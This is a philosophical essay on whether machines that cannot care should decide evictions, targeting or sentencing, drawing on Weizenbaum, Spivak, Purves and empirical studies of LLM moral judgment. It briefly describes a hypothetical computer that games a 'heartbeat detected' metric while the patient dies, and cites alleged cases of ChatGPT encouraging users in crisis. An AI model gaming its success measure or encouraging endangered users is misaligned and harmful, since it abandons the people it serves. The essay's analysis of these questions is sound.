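Critics reply that killing with ordinary weapons is no more respectful. A gun crew may shell a map reference 20 kilometres away without learning who was there, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that it makes little difference to the dignity of the people under attack whether a bomb comes from a machine or a human pilot.

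The comparison with shells only partly works, because the crew or its commander chose that place at that time and could have held fire if they had learned that a school was there. A mine is closer to an autonomous weapon, since nobody chooses its victim. But most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so the comparison could equally count against both weapons. States banned mines mainly because they go on killing civilians for years, not because killing people with a mine is disrespectful to them.

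The dignity argument also has broader implications than its supporters usually draw from it. If dignity requires someone to consider the person before killing them, an officer who only checks for 20 seconds that a target is male doesn't meet that requirement. The victim of such a strike would have the same complaint as the victim of an autonomous drone. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore object to some uses of target-nomination software, even when a person approves every strike.

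Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines might eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. A robot needn't protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He supports a moratorium until machines can treat civilians better than soldiers do, but opposes a permanent ban.

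One of Abraham's sources made a similar point about Lavender, saying they trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The officer added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The machine's lack of emotion prevents killing out of revenge, but it can also remove the reluctance that might make someone check again.

If Arkin's prediction came true, it would be a strong reply to Heyns. Suppose soldiers wrongly attacked civilians in 20 strikes out of 100, and machines did so in 10. Someone who still insisted on soldiers would have to justify the ten extra attacks to the victims, who would probably care more about staying alive than about who had chosen the targets.

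The comparison assumes, however, that the number of strikes stays the same. Staff who can prepare 5 targets a day and get 20 per cent of them wrong will cause one wrongful attack a day. If software is wrong half as often but supplies 100 targets a day, it will cause ten. The officers who described Lavender said it saved a lot of time, and that their superiors kept asking for more targets.

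## What is the argument that machines can calculate but cannot care?

Heyns and Asaro objected to machines that kill people. A broader objection is that machines can calculate but can't care, and so shouldn't make decisions about people. It also applies to machines that decide who gets a job, keeps a home or leaves prison. To *care* about someone is to be disposed to mind how things go for them.

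The argument is clearest where the rules permit mercy but don't require it. Suppose a man rents a flat from a city housing office and owes four months' rent. The office may evict any tenant who owes more than three, but it may also let a tenant stay if eviction would be too harsh. He stopped paying when he missed work to sit with his dying daughter. He is working again, but he has fallen behind on rent twice before, and the office's software estimates a 70 per cent chance that he will do so again. He has no right to stay, so letting him stay would be *mercy*, which means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow.

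### Where the argument comes from

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and worried that its users thought it was intelligent. In his 1976 book, he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his argument rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a kind of computation, so it can be programmed, while choosing depends on judgment, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical things. In these terms, a program can decide that a tenant with a 70 per cent risk must leave, but only a person can choose to evict him.

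In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and may get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". John McCarthy, another pioneer of the field, read Weizenbaum's book as a claim that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He still thought this intelligence would remain alien in some human matters, because a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a person.

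He also opposed psychotherapy by computer, even if it "cured" people, because he feared it would lead patients to see themselves as objects. Surgeons have to keep a psychological distance from a patient while they cut, but he thought they should still think of the patient as a whole person.

It is less clear whether Weizenbaum thought machines would permanently lack judgment. Just Tech's summary says they will "always" lack compassion and wisdom. In the passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum argues more cautiously that since nobody can now make computers wise, people shouldn't now give them tasks that demand wisdom. People can also fail to use judgment. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, notes that Weizenbaum's book quotes Hannah Arendt on government policy-makers who "did not judge; they calculated".

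The philosopher John Haugeland reached a similar view in 1979 by asking what it takes to understand a story. He concluded, according to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, that "computers don't give a damn". He argued that they have no sense of self, so they can't feel embarrassed or ashamed, and that some stories make sense only to a reader who knows what those feelings are like. In one of his examples, a woman's pet rat took fright and ran up the leg of her jeans. She had to take them down in public to rescue it, and passers-by applauded. Language models can now explain why this is funny, so the argument no longer works as a prediction of what programs can say, though it may still be true that nothing is at stake for them when they say it.

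Haugeland traced the computational view of thought to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "Reasoning is but reckoning". Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contrasts reckoning with judgment. For Smith, *reckoning* is the calculation at which computers excel, while *judgment* is careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Judgment requires understanding the difference between a record and the thing it describes, and a commitment to getting the thing right. If the housing file says "unemployed", a reckoning system uses the word as an input, whereas someone with judgment treats it as a claim about a man that may be out of date. Smith thought that existing machines lacked judgment, though he didn't argue that no machine could ever have it. He also feared that people would come to expect only reckoning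 from each other.

*Who cares about a computation?* (Spivak, 2026) begins with the people, often women, who calculated for a living before "computer" came to mean a machine. Alan Turing worked out what they did: they read what was on the page, erased it and wrote something else, turned the page, and kept track of where they were. His model left out why they did it. Some cared about the project, others about their families or about doing mathematics well. Turing's problem didn't require these motives, so omitting them wasn't a flaw, but it means the model describes the calculation and not the whole person.

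Spivak provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular measurement or goal. Suppose someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A person who cared would realise that the measurement had become meaningless and rush to the bed.

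Spivak says that present-day computers don't care, but bets that someone will eventually build one that does. It would have to want things to go well and be bothered when they didn't, and fixing the problem would have to be an easier way to stop being bothered than ignoring it. Spivak also warns that care isn't the same as goodness, because people can care deeply about terrible projects. For example, an official who cares only about the next family on the waiting list might be quick to evict the tenant.

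### What counts as caring?

How easily a machine could care depends on what caring is. Harry Frankfurt, who wrote about caring from the 1980s, thought it was a matter of the will. On his account, people who care about something want it to do well, endorse that desire, and would try to keep it if it began to fade. A passing wish that a tenant will be all right doesn't count. An official who notices that she is becoming indifferent to tenants, and makes herself visit one, still cares about them, even on a day when she feels nothing. Software that minimises arrears has a goal, but that doesn't mean it is committed to that goal. A machine that could examine its own goals and commit itself to some of them might count as caring, even without feelings.

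Other philosophers think caring requires emotion. Agnieszka Jaworska holds that caring about someone means being prone to a pattern of emotions, such as fear when they are in danger and relief when they are safe. She objects that Frankfurt's account demands too much reflection, since small children and some people with Alzheimer's disease clearly care about others. On this view, a machine can't care unless it can have emotions, and whether it can is much harder to establish than whether it has stable goals.

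The ethics of care, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s, puts more weight on how two people interact. Someone who cares pays attention to a particular person, finds out what they need, responds, and notices whether the response helped. An official does this by phoning the tenant, learning that he can repay £40 a month, and checking in the spring how he is managing. Feeling sorry for him without ever phoning doesn't count as care in this sense.

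Machines can already do some of what this tradition describes. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what people do, infers what they are trying to achieve and adopts that aim. An 18-month-old does something similar when handing an adult an object the adult can't reach. Christian considers this kind of help only part of care, because carers must also help in ways nobody has shown them and sometimes refuse what a person wants.

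Someone who cares for a person must also accept them as they are. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, a machine feeds and houses everyone, but babies who seem likely to grow too strong are killed because they would be unhappy in the life it offers.

### The pope's argument

The argument now has the backing of the Catholic Church. On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter on Church teaching) about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that that date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers.

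In paragraphs 99 and 102 to 103, Leo argues that AI systems have no experience of their own and no conscience. When they decide who gets a job or credit, they do so without mercy and without hope that the person might change. He concedes that they can simulate empathy, so his argument doesn't depend on machines sounding cold.

Like Eric Loomis's scores, the tenant's 70 per cent figure describes people with similar records. An official can still hope that the tenant will do better than his record and decide to trust him, and the tenant may do better partly because someone trusted him. The figure could be accurate for tenants whom nobody trusted in this way, but a poor guide to what he would do if somebody did.

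These writers give at least four reasons why someone who doesn't care shouldn't decide. Each can be written as an argument whose first premise is about the decision, the second about anyone who might make it, and the third about machines.

### Seeing what matters

1. To decide well whether to spare the tenant, one has to notice which facts about him matter, and nobody can list them all in advance.
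2. Only someone who cares what happens to him will reliably notice them.
3. Machines don't care what happens to anyone.
4. Therefore machines can't reliably decide well whether to spare him.

Suppose that both of his earlier spells of arrears began when his daughter was in hospital for an operation. The software counts them as two signs that he is unreliable. An official who cared would ask why a man who usually paid had stopped three times, and she would see that the cause of all three had ended with his daughter's death. He also left four letters from the office unopened, which a program might record as a failure to cooperate. Someone who knows what shame is like might guess that he couldn't face them.

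Some philosophers defend the first premise by arguing that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) quotes John McDowell's view that, however subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. It counters that a program can learn from examples without anyone writing out the rules. But someone still has to choose what the program should learn to predict, such as arrears within a year, and Spivak's heartbeat example shows how such a measure can differ from what people care about.

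Of the four arguments, only this one predicts worse results. Its second premise is therefore partly a factual claim, which researchers could test by comparing the decisions of people and machines.

### Acting for the right reasons

1. Whoever evicts or spares the tenant should act for the reasons that make that choice right.
2. To act for a reason, one has to treat it as a reason, so it must matter to one.
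3. Nothing matters to a machine.
4. Therefore a machine can't decide his case in the right way, even if it reaches the right result.

The software might recommend letting him stay because an eviction would cost the office £9,000 and his arrears would probably come to only £4,000. This is the merciful result, but the reason for it has nothing to do with him or his daughter. If the figures were reversed, he would lose his home.

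In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) apply this argument to autonomous weapons. They imagine a racist who joins a just war to kill people of an ethnic group he hates, but who attacks only lawful targets. His conduct is correct, yet most people would think there was something wrong with it. They also consider a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule without being moved by any moral reason. An army may fail to screen out a few such soldiers, but it would be much worse to adopt a policy of recruiting them. Purves and colleagues think sending autonomous weapons to war would resemble that policy, because a machine also lacks any moral reason for what it does.

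The argument requires a decision-maker to do more than track reasons. If programmers added bereavement to the software's inputs, so that its recommendation changed when a tenant's child had died, the system would track that reason. But Purves and colleagues use accounts on which acting for a reason means believing that it counts in favour of the act, or having it strike one as important, and they hold that a machine can do neither.

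They see their objection as a strong reason against using such a machine, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Even if machines came to treat civilians better than soldiers do, as Arkin thinks they might, the argument implies that something would be wrong with their lawful attacks, though sparing civilians may matter more. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, discuss decisions outside war, including how to distribute benefits and burdens, which would include the decision about the flat.

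### Giving a person due regard

1. The office owes the tenant more than a correct result. Whoever decides must take seriously what losing the flat would mean to him.
2. Only someone who can care about him can take this seriously.
3. Machines can't care about anyone.
4. Therefore a machine that decides whether to evict him wrongs him, even if it decides correctly and for a good purpose.

In this argument the wrong is done to the tenant, whereas in the previous one the fault lies in how the decision-maker acts. The wrong is easiest to see when his case is so weak that a careful official would also evict him. Suppose he has written a letter saying that the flat is the last place where his daughter lived. An official who reads it can understand what she is taking from him and tell him so. He still has to leave, but someone has recognised him as a person with a life in that flat. If software handles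 the letter, nobody has recognised him in that way, even if the software gives the letter the correct weight.

A chatbot could write a kinder letter than a tired official would. But the kindness matters to the recipient partly because he assumes someone meant it, just as a letter of condolence would lose its value if he learned that a stranger had forged it. Leo can therefore concede that machines simulate empathy and still argue that they cannot care.

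Heyns makes this kind of argument against autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins trace the disrespect to the machine's inability to understand the value of a human life. Robert Sparrow takes a related view in *Robots and Respect*, though he accepts that the case for letting machines choose targets in at least some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. Weizenbaum likewise objects that computer therapy treats the patient as less than a whole person, whether or not it works.

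### Answering for the result

1. Whoever chooses to evict the tenant must be able to answer for it, which includes accepting blame and trying to make amends if the choice was wrong.
2. Only someone to whom the harm matters can do this.
3. Harm to the tenant doesn't matter to a machine.
4. Therefore a machine should not make the choice.

Suppose a housing office evicts a tenant, he loses his job while sleeping in his car, and it turns out that he would have repaid everything he owed. If software made the decision, it can produce an explanation and even an apology. But it can't regret what happened, and punishing it would cause it no hardship. An official who made the decision can admit she was wrong, and the memory may make her slower to evict the next tenant.

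In his 1972 article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum warned of a world in which "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", so nobody has a basis for challenging it. The usual reply is that responsibility can be traced to the people who built or adopted the machine. Someone who holds this version of the argument can accept that and still say it gives the tenant the wrong answer. The manager who bought the software can answer for buying it and for its error rate, but she can't tell the tenant why she evicted him, because she never considered whether to.

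The difference is clearer in decisions about mercy. When the rules settle a case, an official can defend the result by pointing to them. Here the rules allowed the office either to evict him or to let him stay, so a full answer to "why did you put me out?" has to come from someone who chose to evict him and could have chosen otherwise.

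## Does it follow that machines should not decide?

All four arguments depend on the premise that machines don't care, but in different ways. If the problem is that software misses what matters about the tenant, better software would solve it, provided it detected as much as a good official does. But greater accuracy wouldn't help if the problem is that nobody minded whether he lost his home.

### Do machines miss what matters?

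Researchers have begun to test the argument about seeing what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with members of the public. Both answered questions about 12 short moral cases from earlier research, including which features of each case mattered morally. Then 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the public at identifying the relevant features, and none did worse.

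Published cases already leave out most of what doesn't matter, so Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did worse than the public, and the other three did about as well. The gaps were modest. The results imply that raters would prefer the public's answer to that of the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 59% of the time. The researchers had also picked the best human answer to each case, which favored the public. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

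Newer models seem harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, both in a clean version and with distractions such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. They then measured how close in meaning each model's lists of relevant features were with and without the distractions. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for a model's lists for two unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

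A model can be consistent and still be wrong. The researchers point out that a model that gave the same generic answer every time would get a perfect score for consistency. They relied on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on clean cases.

What the file contains matters a great deal for the tenant. If it lists the dates of his daughter's operations on page 3 and his missed payments on page 9, a current language model would probably connect them. The arrears software, which reads a fixed list of inputs, would not. If nobody wrote the dates down, the model would have to ask. In the harder 2025 test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the public at identifying what further information was needed. But this helps only if the office lets the model ask and the tenant is willing to answer.

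Caring doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues point out in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people. An official who has lost a child herself may understand this tenant very well but barely think about the family waiting for a flat. So it is doubtful that only someone who cares will notice what matters, at least when the facts are written down.

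### Does moral knowledge need a social life?

DeVita (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, argues that written cases leave out the most important knowledge, which people gain by living among others and seeing how they react. This experience teaches people what they owe each other and shapes what they notice later. A machine can't have such experience, so in DeVita's view it lacks the knowledge a serious decision requires.

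One objection is that a machine could learn from records of human judgments instead. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg have proposed this for choosing who receives a kidney. Surveys would show which features people consider relevant, such as age and time on the waiting list, and designers would remove the influence of features that introduce bias, such as race. DeVita replies that people often break their own rules in unusual situations and are right to do so. The majority's choice in a survey may also be wrong, and even people who agreed on the features could disagree about how much each should count.

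These are good reasons not to treat a survey as a moral authority. But doctors have social experience and still disagree about whether a patient's health should outweigh time on the waiting list. People also learn a lot about grief from what others tell them, and a 23-year-old housing official may have to learn about it that way. Language models have learned from an enormous number of such accounts.

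DeVita's more worrying evidence is about conduct, including lawsuits against OpenAI over a suicide and a killing in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged users who were in a dangerous state of mind. If the allegations are true, the model kept talking when anyone who cared would have tried to get help. Kilov and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that good written answers don't show how a model would behave in practice. Such failures are a strong reason not to rely on a model in a crisis, but they don't show that a lack of social experience caused them or that better training couldn't prevent them.

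### What ratings of compassion measure

Models also do well when people rate their advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas, given by GPT-4o and by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

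Good prose may partly explain such results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies that the style of the answers produced this advantage, and that undergraduates wrote the human answers.

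Ratings of compassion show a similar pattern, even when AI is compared with trained people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. In one, GPT-4 and five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replied to ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences. On a five-point scale, raters gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 for compassion and the volunteers' 3.47. The gap was 0.83 points among raters who didn't know the source and 0.38 among those who did. However, the raters were onlookers, and the volunteers normally help people by telephone.

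Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, tested recipients instead. In the last of their four studies, 148 people described six experiences of their own and chose whether a person or an AI should reply to each. They chose a person 58 per cent of the time. Most later received real replies to one or two of their descriptions. They rated the AI's replies as more empathetic than the human ones, and said the AI's replies made them feel more heard.

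The usual reply is that these ratings measure words and not concern. One of Wenger and colleagues' own results supports this, since participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had. A model writes such a reply in seconds and gives up nothing to do so, which suggests that participants were inferring effort from the text. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy" and compares it to averaging a crowd's guesses at the weight of a cow, which cancels out individual mistakes. In the same way, a model combines the ways countless people have comforted each other and leaves out much of their clumsiness.

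High ratings therefore don't refute any of the four arguments. A warm letter from a machine could even make matters worse if it led the tenant to believe that a person had thought about his case.

### Advice has the same blind spots

The argument about seeing is also a problem for the view that machines should advise and people should decide. If software can't tell what matters about the tenant, its recommendation to evict him is as unreliable as its decision would be. Kilov and colleagues noted in 2025 that a moral adviser and an independent agent both have to pick out the relevant features of a case before they can judge it. A summary that leaves out the hospital dates will mislead an official who reads only the summary, however much she cares.

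An adviser doesn't have to notice everything, though. If a model and an official each found 80 per cent of the facts that matter in a typical file, and missed facts independently of each other, together they would find 96 per cent. The model would then be a useful adviser even if 80 per cent isn't good enough for a decision. But the official has to read the file herself. If she only checks the points on the model's list, she will find at most 80 per cent.

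The argument therefore supports a rule about how officials should use software, but doesn't by itself distinguish advising from deciding. By this argument, a model reliable enough for an official to follow without opening the file would also be reliable enough to decide. Anyone who still objected to letting it decide would need one of the other three arguments.

### The bored judge

Purves and colleagues object to machines that do the right thing without any moral reason, but people do this too. A clerk may let a tenant stay because an eviction takes more paperwork. A judge may pass a fair sentence while thinking about something else. If a decision is defective whenever the person making it doesn't care, these decisions are defective, and so are many others in public administration.

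One could require only that the decision-maker be *able* to care. A bored judge would meet this requirement and a machine would not, but it is hard to see what the tenant gains from an ability that the judge doesn't use. The best answer is that she might still use it. A letter about a dead child can startle a judge who wasn't listening, and a colleague can tell her to pay attention. The ability to care is then valuable because it gives the tenant some chance of actual care. That chance depends on working conditions, and may be quite high with an official who meets him and close to zero with one who signs 400 recommendations a day.

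Susienka (2026) takes a harder line in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold", and that it reflects badly on us if it does. On this view, the bored judge is failing at part of the job. That seems right as a criticism of the judge, but it doesn't show that software would be worse. An office choosing between indifferent clerks and indifferent software would have to compare them on other grounds, such as accuracy.

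Another reply to Purves and colleagues is that the people behind the software may have had the right reasons. A city council, moved by cases like this tenant's, might forbid the office to evict anyone whose child died in the past year. Software that applied the rule would be carrying out the council's decision, much as an executor carries out a will. The tenant would probably be safer with this rule than with an official who might not feel sorry for him. But the rule wouldn't help a man who fell behind while nursing the nephew he had brought up, because the council didn't think of cases like his. Mercy is mostly for cases that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, so the argument about right reasons is more convincing in those cases than in routine ones.

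### Could a machine care?

These replies all grant that machines don't care, but a functionalist might dispute that. *Functionalism* is the view that a state is a certain kind of mental state because of what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes a creature protect itself.

On this approach, caring about the tenant would be a lasting pattern of attention and action. A system that cared about him would notice news that affected him, find out what he needed, give up some of its other aims to help him, and check later whether the help had worked. It would also keep helping him if its measure of success looked fine but he was not doing well. Care ethicists expect much of this from people, and nothing on the list obviously requires a human body.

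Even emotion may be something a machine could have. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom DeVita quotes, describes affect as a capacity to combine many streams of information and evaluation, and so redirect the mind when a challenge arises. DeVita infers that chatbots lack affect from their failure to change course when users were in danger. But by Railton's description, a model that reliably did change course would seem to have some affect. This fits poorly with DeVita's view that there is no reason to think a machine could ever be an empath.

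Critics of functionalism answer that something could follow the whole pattern and feel nothing. For Jaworska, who ties caring to emotions, a system without feelings would only be acting as if it cared. Others think caring requires a stake in what happens. Currie argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that GPT has no interests or values of its own. Susienka adds that compassion can grow out of shared vulnerability. An official can imagine losing a home because she could lose hers.

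If having something at stake means having something of one's own to lose, the requirement looks too strong. A dying nurse with nothing left to gain or lose can still care deeply about a patient. The critics may mean that what happens to the tenant has to matter to the system for the tenant's sake. That is more plausible, but a functionalist will say that mattering in this way consists of the very pattern in question, so the disagreement remains.

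Current models show parts of the pattern. They can list what matters in a case, identify missing information and write replies that make people feel heard. Whether the pattern lasts depends largely on how people set up the system. A chatbot that answers the tenant's letter in March won't check on him in May unless someone has given it a memory, a task and permission to write to him. No one knows whether any model feels anything. There is no accepted test, and a model's statements are poor evidence because it learned to write from text in which people describe their feelings.

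Researchers could learn more about the functional side of caring by giving a system a measure of success that it can satisfy while the person it is supposed to help gets worse, as in Spivak's example of the recorded heartbeat. A system that abandoned the measure and helped the person would satisfy one part of the functionalist's definition. That wouldn't persuade someone who thinks caring requires feeling. For now, a housing office can't honestly tell a tenant that its software cares about him, but it can at least find him an official who can care.

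### Decisions within a relationship

Susienka bases the argument about regard on *recognition respect*, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as persons. Susienka argues that in some roles this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of a decision, which means endorsing it for this particular person while aware of what it will do to their life. Judges owe this to defendants, and doctors to patients. If a doctor only reports that the software advises against a treatment, nobody has taken responsibility for the judgment, even if every expert would agree with it.

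Susienka thinks the people who hand over such decisions lose something too. Judges who have to face the people they sentence have a reason to keep asking whether the law is good, but they are likely to stop if they only pass on a machine's results.

Because the duty comes from a relationship, the argument applies to some decisions much better than others. A city that has been a man's landlord for years plausibly owes him more than a bank owes a stranger who applies online for a credit card. Susienka also allows exceptions. People who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and a society may sometimes reasonably accept the loss in exchange for other benefits.

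A critic could say that accurate software, which treats everyone alike, shows more respect than a hearing before a prejudiced official. Susienka replies that such equal treatment still leaves everyone unrecognised. This reply is persuasive if the official is merely imperfect, but less so if she despises the tenant, since contempt is surely worse than no recognition.

People do seem to value a human source for its own sake. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues report nine studies in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). More than 6,000 participants rated AI-generated messages as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The effect came mainly from messages that expressed shared feelings and care. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry suggests that people can use genuine empathy to predict how close and committed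 someone will be in future, and that easy or automated empathy is a much weaker guide. An official who is moved by the tenant's letter may take his call next month, but the tenant can't infer anything from a program's condolences about what the office will do.

Those studies tested messages of comfort, which differ from decisions such as an eviction. Sarah Bankins and colleagues studied decisions in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), an experiment on personnel management. Participants generally reported more respectful treatment when a person decided than when an AI did. They also felt better treated when the decision went their way, and on some measures they preferred a favorable decision from an AI to an unfavorable one from a person.

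However, a person can feel respected without being respected. Susienka doubts that having people review the software's output would be enough, partly because reviewers are under pressure to agree with it. But an official under no pressure would also show the man no regard if she signed without reading his letter. She wouldn't be acting for the right reasons either, because she wouldn't know what they were.

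The arguments about right reasons and regard therefore require much more than a human in the loop. The official needs the tenant's letter, time to think about it and the power to let him stay, and she has to use them. If that takes an hour, she can decide eight cases a day. If her office sends her 400 a day, having her sign the other 392 doesn't meet the standard.

### Can the institution answer instead?

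Cities answer for mistakes all the time. They can pay the tenant compensation, find him another flat, apologise and correct the software. He probably needs these things more than a clerk's remorse, and the clerk couldn't provide most of them. The argument that only someone to whom the harm matters can answer for it also seems to rule out too much. A housing office has no feelings, so if the premise applied to institutions, none of them could answer for anything, even if people made all their decisions.

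Its defenders can reply that an institution answers for its decisions through people. Before a city can apologise properly, someone has to find out what happened and accept on its behalf that it was wrong. Susienka warns that a community can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody acknowledges having any. The tenant would then find nobody who could tell him why he in particular had to leave.

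The office could fix this without having a person make every decision. It could appoint an official to take over any case that a tenant questions. She would read the file and either reverse the decision or adopt it as her own, and could then explain a choice she had made herself. She could review a £20 late fee after the tenant had paid it, but she would have to review an eviction while he still had the flat, so she would be the one deciding whether he stayed.
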